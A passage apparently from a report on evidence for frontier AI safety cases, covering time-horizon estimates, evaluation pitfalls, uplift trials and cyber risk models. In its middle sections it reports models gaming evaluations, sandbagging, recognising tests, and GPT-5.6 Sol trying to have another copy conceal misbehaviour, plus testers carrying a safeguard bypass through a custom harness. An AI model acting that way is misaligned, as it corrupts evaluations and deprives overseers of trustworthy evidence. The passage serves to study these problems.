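Repeated attempts cost attackers money. At a 30% success rate and 100 million tokens per attempt, an attacker using Mythos Preview would need about 330 million tokens per successful takeover, or 170 to 930 million across the Wilson interval for that rate. OpenAI recommends that testers report the expected cost per success as well as the success rate, because even a low rate may matter if retries are cheap.

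### Time horizons

METR reports a model's capability as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs to complete tasks that METR predicts the model will succeed at half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually works much faster than the expert.

To estimate it, METR uses about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which range from one second to over 20 hours. It pays skilled people to do them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no successful times, a researcher estimates the length. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

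p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit on many random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

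The same formula gives the task length for any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. With those values, the model would succeed at 100-hour tasks 22% of the time, and its success rate would not fall to 5% until tasks reached about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so the 1,600-hour figure is not credible. But 5% is the success rate that matters in the cyber safety case, and the published 12-hour horizon is a poor guide to it, because it doesn't mean that the model can't complete longer tasks.

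Even the 12 hours is shaky. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to fix an upper limit. In March, METR (2026) published an analysis of how its statistical choices affect the estimate:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
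|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Extra successes on very easy tasks lower the horizon because the curve has only two adjustable values. A few failures on those tasks force it into a shallow slope, and a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Task lengths also need correcting because human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within about threefold of the true length, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear. To correct for this, it added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards, a method it considers very uncertain.

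METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on the public tasks, which could explain the result for private tasks, and Anthropic said it hadn't. METR thinks the more likely explanation is that the model is particularly good at optimisation problems, which are common among the public tasks. It still considers the mix of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction.

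Critics outside METR have found similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task of two to four hours. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude. If the estimates are that uncertain at 80%, where data are plentiful, the far end of the curve is a weak basis for a safety case.

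*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new suite has much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of the judgement tasks required models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Progress has continued on tasks that software can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

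OpenAI's own records give a much lower figure for everyday research. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. The task length at which they succeeded half the time was therefore probably a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's suite. Both results can be right, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while research inside a company depends on context and often has no clear finish. A safety case should use whichever kind of task is closer to the harm. For hacking, that is probably METR's kind, since an intruder can tell whether the break-in worked.

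### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

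| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats in five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the testers drop the attempts where it cheated.

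Each of these treatments affects the estimate. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure means assuming that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, though it may have just found a quicker way. Counting it as a success means assuming that the model could have. Excluding the attempt seems fairer, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

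METR's standard method makes sense for tracking progress. For an inability argument, it errs toward underestimating capability, when the developer has to rule out the higher figures as well. If the feared harm is hacking, some of the cheating is also direct evidence of that skill. GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, so counting this as a failure would understate its ability to hack.

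METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems a fair judgement, but it rested partly on the developer's own results.

OpenAI reports that METR's initial estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, also changed, falling from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disallowed attempts that had exploited a shortcut.

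### Harness, budget and time

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

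Both scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the foundation treats it that way, but the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do. A safety case that cited only the score from the standard harness would have reported a large weakness that nearly disappears with software the developer already had.

OpenAI saw a similar effect when it ran GPT-5.5 on its own simulated networks. The model did better with a harness that used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long run as the text grows. OpenAI also describes harnesses that let a model finish a task it never completes with a simpler harness. A developer can't correct for that by multiplying the simpler harness's score by a safety factor, because that score is zero.

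Long tasks are especially sensitive because errors compound. If each step of a 32-step attack succeeds independently 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. A harness that helps the model recover from half its mistakes would raise the success rate to 95% per step and 19% for the whole attack, which would take the invented developer from within its limit to well over it.

Measured capability also depends on the token budget. OpenAI cites AISI tests on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so a tester can't infer from these results where the gains would stop. A developer can at least reason about an attacker's budget, and whether everyone should test with the same one is a question for shared reference assumptions.

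Elicitation takes people's time as well as tokens, and outside testers get little of it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra and received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR (2026) had ten business days for its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and used five tasks. Attackers have as long as the model stays available, so a four-day result is weak evidence of what a determined person could do in a year, even if the testers made no mistakes.

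OpenAI now asks testers to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, the agent software, or harness, that its customers use. This is a sensible minimum, since testers would otherwise miss abilities that ordinary users can already reach. But testing shouldn't be limited to Codex, because attackers can build their own harnesses. In one AISI exercise, expert testers used Codex to write a custom harness that carried a method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards from one request to the next.

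### Faulty tasks

A model can also fail because the task is broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers have widely used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the set, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set, so a model could lose up to 16 percentage points without making a mistake.

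The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise a score. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

For an inability argument, faulty tasks are more dangerous than leaked ones. If the invented developer's simulated network had a misconfigured server that made it impossible to break into, the model would fail all 300 attempts and the calculation would still give an upper limit of 1%. Testers can guard against this by first having a human expert break into the network under the same conditions. METR's human timings partly serve as such a check, though it has no successful human attempt for some of its tasks. Testers should also read a sample of the failed attempts, as OpenAI recommends, to find missing files, unreliable tools and refusals. If the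 model refused in 100 of the 300 attempts, only 200 tested its skill, and the upper limit rises to 1.5%.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. How much this matters depends on what the test measures. If it measures conduct, such as whether a model lies, a model that behaves well only under observation will look safer than it is. In a capability test, noticing the test lowers the score only if the model also has a reason to fail and acts on it, which researchers call sandbagging. A sandbagging model would fail all 300 attempts for the same reason, so more attempts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

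OpenAI describes one attempt to look for this. Apollo Research, a British non-profit, gave GPT-5.5 tests in which the model could see that a high score might lead its developer to remove the skill or cancel its release. The model still scored 100% on two tests and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The figure was 0% in the comparison samples.

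The scores are less reassuring than they look, because a model that suspects a test for sandbagging has a good reason to answer correctly. Its honesty there is weaker evidence about how it behaves on tests it doesn't suspect. Apollo's comparison samples at least make the finding easier to interpret. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI researchers complained that many studies of scheming (secret misbehaviour by a model) relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. They wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously.

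Researchers disagree about how worrying the present evidence is. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Mallen also warned that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the specific test settings. These views are compatible, since a developer could reasonably rely on Mallen's evidence for a current model and still refuse to assume the same of the next one.

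METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI told it of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents. If a later model showed far fewer of them, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think ordinary testing before release can settle whether a model has learned this, because finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

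Testers have somewhat better options for a capability estimate. They can fine-tune the model to succeed on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. They can read its reasoning, if the developer gives them access and hasn't trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. They can also look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks while solving hard ones. None of this proves that a model did its best, so if the model often recognises tests, an inability argument needs some explanation of why the model wouldn't hold back.

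### What a report has to state

Another organisation can reuse a capability estimate only if it knows how the testers got it. OpenAI's guidance lists what a report should cover: the claim, the content of the tests, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and checks for problems such as cheating or the system detecting that it is being tested. The guidance doesn't list a confidence interval.

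Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, do ask for one. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require an inventory of safety claims from anyone who submits a paper arguing that a frontier model is safe enough. For each claim, the researchers would state which checkpoint they tested, in what environment, with what other components, and with what uncertainty. Their checklist doesn't ask for a token budget, however, so a useful report needs to draw on both lists. For the cyber example, it might contain the following:

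| Item | What the developer would state |
|---|---|
| Claim | With strong elicitation, the model breaks into a small company's network in at most 1% of attempts |
| Tasks | One simulated network without active defenders, which a human expert has broken into |
| System | The checkpoint, its reasoning setting, and which safeguards were off |
| Elicitation | The harness, tools and fine-tuning, and how many days the testers spent |
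| Budget | Tokens and time per attempt, and whether performance was still rising at the limit |
| Scoring | What counts as a break-in, how far the model got, and how the testers treated cheating |
| Checks | The number of refusals and broken runs, and any signs that the model recognised the test |
| Uncertainty | No successes in 300 attempts, so at most about 1% on this network, with no estimate for others |

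An honest entry in the last row shows that the developer's claim is too broad. The developer would have to limit the claim to this one network or explain why the result should apply to others.

Publishing the full details of a capability test could help attackers, because a harness that makes a model better at hacking tests can also make it better at real hacking. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. By default, researchers publish the prompts, code and scoring rules. If that would be dangerous, they show the material to a confidential panel and publish a summary. If they can't show it even to a panel, they may mention the result as context but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

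That last rule would be useful in safety cases too, because it would stop secrecy from strengthening a claim. But a conference rule wouldn't cover many of the estimates behind model releases, because developers publish them in their own system cards (reports that accompany a new model), which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy that peer review gives. That is true of some papers, but probably not of a system card due out on launch day. They would also limit the confidential panel to five papers a cycle in its trial phase.

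Comparisons between models need the same details reported for both. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model had taken over. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings. The nine missing tasks are 7% of the test, enough to move Fable's average by several points either way.

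Estimates from different dates are also hard to compare if the task suite has changed. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it revised its estimates for many earlier models so that readers could compare old and new models on the same tasks. A developer who takes one time horizon from the old suite and another from the new one can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

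## Risk parameters and the step from capability to harm

A developer can know exactly what a model can do without knowing how much harm it will cause, because harm also depends on risk parameters such as how many people try to misuse the model, how often they would have succeeded without the model, and how much damage each success does. In the invented cyber safety case, the developer simply assumed 200 attackers a year and $1 million of damage per attack.

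### A simple risk model

Suppose people attempt some harmful project A times a year, and a share b of those attempts would succeed without the AI model. With the AI model, the success rate is u times as high. Then:

Extra successes a year = A × b × (u − 1)

Subtracting 1 removes the successes that would have happened anyway. Multiplying the result by H, the average harm per success, gives the expected extra harm per year.

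| Parameter | Meaning | Evidence that could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (A) | How many times a year people try, including failures | Police and intelligence records, insurance claims, seized criminal records |
| Baseline success rate (b) | The share of attempts that succeed by other available means | Control groups in trials, past cases, exercises with human attackers |
| Uplift ratio (u) | The success rate with the AI model, divided by b | Randomised trials |
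| Harm per success (H) | The average loss when an attempt succeeds | Insurance claims, surveys of victims, models of rare disasters |

Attempts are hard to count because attackers don't report their failures, and victims often hide attacks or never notice them. Average harm is hard to estimate when a few disasters account for most of the total. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $0.5 million and the other costs $100 million, the mean is about $1.5 million. But an analyst with records of 50 attacks has a 61% chance of seeing no disaster, and would estimate the mean at $0.5 million in that case.

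The baseline depends on what people could use instead. If an older public model already multiplies the success rate by 1.3 compared with a search engine, and the new one multiplies it by 1.42, releasing the new model raises the success rate by only about 9% over the older one. That 9% is the right figure for a single release decision. But eight successive releases that each added 9% would roughly double the success rate, and each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

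The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts, though a useful model may attract more attackers. And it fails when the baseline is zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. The cyber safety case had this problem, since all 200 of its attackers would have failed without the model. The developer then has to use the difference between the success rates with and without the model, and has no past attacks to use in estimating the number of attempts.

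### A trial of novices in a laboratory

Randomised trials are the most direct evidence on uplift. The largest public one in a biology laboratory is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A control group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each came from.

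The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This does not prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer who cited it as showing "no significant uplift" would be relying largely on its lack of statistical power.

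After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimated uplift ratio was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

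Put the pooled estimate into the formula, with an invented 50 attempts a year and a baseline of 1%:

50 × 0.01 × (1.42 − 1) = 0.21 extra successes a year

The ends of the interval give −0.13 and 0.81. If each success caused $100 million of harm, the expected extra harm would be $21 million a year, with a range of −$13 million to $81 million. The negative end would mean that the models misled more people than they helped. That is possible, but a cautious developer would use the upper end rather than claim a benefit.

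That range covers only the uncertainty in the uplift ratio. If there could be anywhere from 10 to 200 attempts a year, and the baseline success rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, then at the upper uplift of 2.62 the extra successes would range from 0.016 to 16 a year, a thousandfold difference. A larger trial would leave most of that uncertainty in place.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, so participants worked mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. They got access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, or for models given better tools. Their result is even weaker evidence for a model released at the end of 2026.

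### From a laboratory task to an attack

The 1.42 is an estimate for one task, and an attack requires many. If three independent steps each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become 2.9 times as likely to succeed. But a step that already succeeds 90% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.11, and if everybody fails at a step and the AI model can't help with it, the uplift for the whole attack is zero. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, slightly below the 1.42 for one task.

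The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. They did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say the results do not show that a participant could carry out a complete project alone.

Other differences could make real uplift larger. Participants could work only in four-hour sessions, with no study at home, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image. A determined attacker has more time and may learn to use the models better, although within the trial heavier users did no better at growing cells. So the task-level ratio could be too high or too low for a completed attack, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this error.

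### Asking experts

Researchers can't measure the risk of an attack on a power grid by running a trial in which volunteers attempt one. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a 2025 study, argues that early AI risk models will have to rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists to estimate numbers that nobody has measured. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method to estimate the risks of nuclear plants.

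In the Delphi method, experts first answer separately and give their reasons. They then see the group's answers and revise their own in one or more further rounds. Answering separately makes it harder for a confident or senior person to steer the group. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) calls the method the gold standard, but says that it takes months of coordination, which puts it out of reach for most risk assessments.

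Large panels are possible when the questions are broad. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Such answers may help a government set priorities, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many attempts there will be or how often they will succeed.

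The biology trial is a rare check on experts' forecasts. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with language models would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecast for the group with language models was about five times too high.

Because experts are scarce and slow, some researchers use language models in their place. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built a Delphi panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It works as follows:

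1. The program assigns each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and asks it for the probability of an event.
2. It calculates the mean and the standard deviation of the 50 answers. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the panel has reached consensus and stops.
3. Otherwise every copy sees a summary of the round and the individual answers, and answers again. There are at most five rounds.
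4. The final estimate is a weighted average, in which copies whose answers varied least between rounds count most.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the panel's answers were less extreme than the humans'.

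They then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning the published template for a cyber inability argument, the same template in which the York engineers found a gap. The panel gave seven of the doubts a probability between 62% and 73%. These included that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes its way past fine-tuning. (Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could remove or reduce most of these doubts with further work.)

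When they repeated the procedure ten times, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They see this reproducibility as an advantage over human panels. It helps an auditor rerun the calculation, but 50 copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is little evidence that the answer is right. The panel gave similar probabilities for seven quite different doubts, which may partly reflect its tendency to give moderate answers. The weighting is also questionable because it favours a simulated expert that ignores what the others said.

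### A ransomware model worked through

The most detailed published attempt to combine the parameters comes from SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the harm per success. The researchers first estimate a baseline without useful AI, then consider how AI would change each factor.

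One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on firms with roughly 75 to 250 employees. A criminal group of about ten people enters through a known flaw in software that faces the internet, steals data, encrypts the firm's files and demands payment. The baseline is:

| Factor | Most likely value | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
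| Chance of success | 6.4% | ranges given for each step |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $0.3 million to $1.5 million |

Multiplying 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million gives about $102 million a year.

To reach ten groups, Murray and colleagues start from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. They extrapolated that figure from the 193 affiliates of one large operation, LockBit. They assume that about 200 of the 700 are skilled ten-person groups, that 40% of these target firms of the right size, and that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data. About 29% of the remaining 32 would enter through a software flaw, which leaves nine or ten. The estimates for skilled groups and firm size are mainly judgement, and the last two percentages come from industry surveys and reports.

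They estimate the number of attempts a year in three ways: 150 from a group's working capacity, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a group motivated. They settle on 200, giving most weight to capacity. But the two higher estimates assume a success rate of about 10%, and the risk model later gives 6.4%. At that rate, those estimates rise to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the stated range.

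The estimate from past successes also has a problem with units. It assumes three or four successful attacks a year per person. Part of the evidence for this is LockBit's record of about three victims a year per affiliate, but elsewhere the risk model treats an affiliate as a whole group. If three is the rate for a group, the calculation gives about 30 attempts a year instead of 350. Court cases against individual members support the higher rate, so the original reading may be right. Outsiders can raise this question only because Murray and colleagues published their working.

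The success rate is a product of nine steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

The first three steps are getting in, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights. Statistics on individual steps are rare, so Murray and colleagues reasoned from typical defences in firms of this size, and one outside expert reviewed the baseline. The ranges are wide enough that multiplying the lowest values for every step gives 0.1% and multiplying the highest gives 43%, although such extremes would seldom occur together.

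The harm figures rely on surveys by the security company Sophos. Murray and colleagues take an average payment of $106,000, scale it to a mean of $550,000 using the previous year's ratio of mean to median demands, and assume that 30% of victims pay. They acknowledge that Sophos may have asked firms about their worst attack, which would raise the figures.

As a check, they multiplied the ransom income per person by about 3,000 criminals worldwide and got $600 million a year. An outside estimate put all ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. This makes a tenfold error in the total less likely, but it can't confirm the individual factors, because overestimating the number of groups and underestimating the number of attempts could give the same product.

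### How the experts changed the numbers

To add AI to the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each expert considered increasingly hard tasks and estimated how a factor, such as the number of criminal groups, would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve each task. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, a full set was 50 estimates per expert, though the researchers skipped factors that were already near certain.

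For each estimate, the expert gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. An expert might answer that there would be between 150 and 900 attempts a year, probably 300, with 80% confidence. The nine experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. A simulation drew many random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of total damage.

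The experts roughly agreed on probabilities but differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. For quantities, the spread widened as the tasks got harder. This may partly be because probabilities can't exceed 100%, unlike quantities. Experts ought to have given wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size, and another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty.

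The human panel covered only this one scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert checked for implausible values. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Over the whole risk model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

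The simulated experts' figures for AI as of October 2025 give a 5% to 95% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion for annual ransomware damage. For AI that could solve every benchmark task, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and most of that range overlaps with the second.

Some results come partly from the method. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One reason is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the simulation takes the mean as:

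(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the number of groups ranges from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10 and the estimated risk drops by about a quarter.

The risk models also assume that criminals can use the AI model with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve in response. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers can still get around most of them. A developer whose safety case relies on safeguards would have to add a factor for the share of attackers the safeguards stop, and support it with separate evidence.

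### Confidence in the whole argument

A decision-maker also needs to know how far to trust the reasoning behind a risk estimate. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference between an estimate and confidence in it with a weather forecaster who expects sun and has been right 19 times out of 20. The forecast is sun, and the forecaster's record gives 95% confidence in it.

They took a small fragment of the cyber inability template, with seven components that all have to hold, and combined the confidence in each in two ways. One method multiplies the seven probabilities. The other adds up the seven doubts. Either way, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% in every component:

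0.993^7 ≈ 0.95, and 7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%

If the developer is only 95% sure of each component, confidence in the conclusion falls to 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. A full safety case has far more than seven components. Some of them are forecasts, such as whether managers would take a profitable model offline within a day. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of such a forecast.

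These results depend on how the argument is built. If two independent arguments each give 80% confidence in the same claim, together they give 96%, because both would have to fail. But two arguments about one AI model are seldom independent, since they usually share test results and testers. A developer can also be more confident in a weaker claim, such as that damage will probably stay below some amount, than in the claim that there is no unacceptable risk. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is very difficult to put credible numbers on confidence, but that trying to do so improves a safety case by showing which doubts matter most.

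### Whether the numbers help anyone decide

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They argue that the figures are still worth publishing because specific numbers help experts see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when everyone has only called a risk "moderate". They also object to the usual practice of setting a capability threshold and adding safeguards once a model crosses it. A developer that never estimates the risk can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough.

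One objection is that multiplying ten guesses gives a less trustworthy number than making one direct guess. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether these estimates were any more accurate than describing an AI model to experts and asking them for the yearly damage. The commenter also doubted that the factors would stay constant, since attacks might increase once they became very profitable and defenders might spend more once they were losing too much money.

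Krys, one of SaferAI's authors, agreed that the static nature of the risk models was probably their biggest drawback, but wasn't confident that the direct question would do better. Neither side had a comparison of the two methods. Researchers could ask two panels to forecast the next year's ransomware losses, one factor by factor and the other directly, and see which came closer. That would test the baseline, but not forecasts about AI models that don't exist yet.

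The commenter's second point applies to cyber risk models in general. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), attackers adapt constantly, so models built on past data quickly become obsolete, and an attack on one system can spread to others. Insurers still push for estimates in money because they need to compare cyber risk with other business risks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also converts test results into risk estimates, in this case for self-spreading programs, and similarly warns that its sample is small and its evidence fragmentary.

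Using such numbers is easiest to justify when the decision doesn't depend on their exact values. In the invented cyber safety case, the developer's estimate of $2 million in damage a year assumes 200 attackers, which nobody can confirm. The developer could instead state that, if 1% of attackers succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the total stays within the $10 million limit unless more than 1,000 people a year attempt an attack. A reviewer could then ask the police or an insurer whether 1,000 is plausible, which is easier to answer than whether the true number is 200.

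This doesn't help when the uncertainty is as large as in SaferAI's ransomware model. Any limit between $9 million and $1.75 billion falls inside the range for the AI of October 2025, so a developer could choose defensible inputs that put the estimated risk above or below the limit. The scenario also covers only one kind of ransomware attack on one size of firm. A developer whose limit applies to all cyber damage would have to add many more such estimates, and Murray and colleagues say their nine scenarios don't cover the total.

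## Certification and the bodies that could provide it

An outside body that certifies an input estimate vouches for one specific claim about it. For the 1% success rate in the invented cyber safety case, the body could issue at least three kinds of certificate. With a calculation certificate, it would vouch that the developer applied its stated method correctly. With an accuracy certificate, it would vouch that the result is true of the model, within a stated margin. With a safety certificate, it would vouch that the conclusion of the safety case follows.

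### What each certificate needs

| Certificate | What the certifier signs | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | No successes in 300 attempts give an upper limit of 1% under the stated formula | Records of the attempts, the scoring rule and the formula | The records only |
| Accuracy | With strong elicitation, the model breaks into networks like this one at most 1% of the time | The certifier's own attempts, several other networks, a human expert's break-in, the model's reasoning | The exact checkpoint with its safeguards off, for weeks |
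| Safety | The release adds less than $10 million a year in expected damage | All of the above, plus data on attackers and losses and the plan for release | Staff, internal records, and police or insurance data from outside the company |

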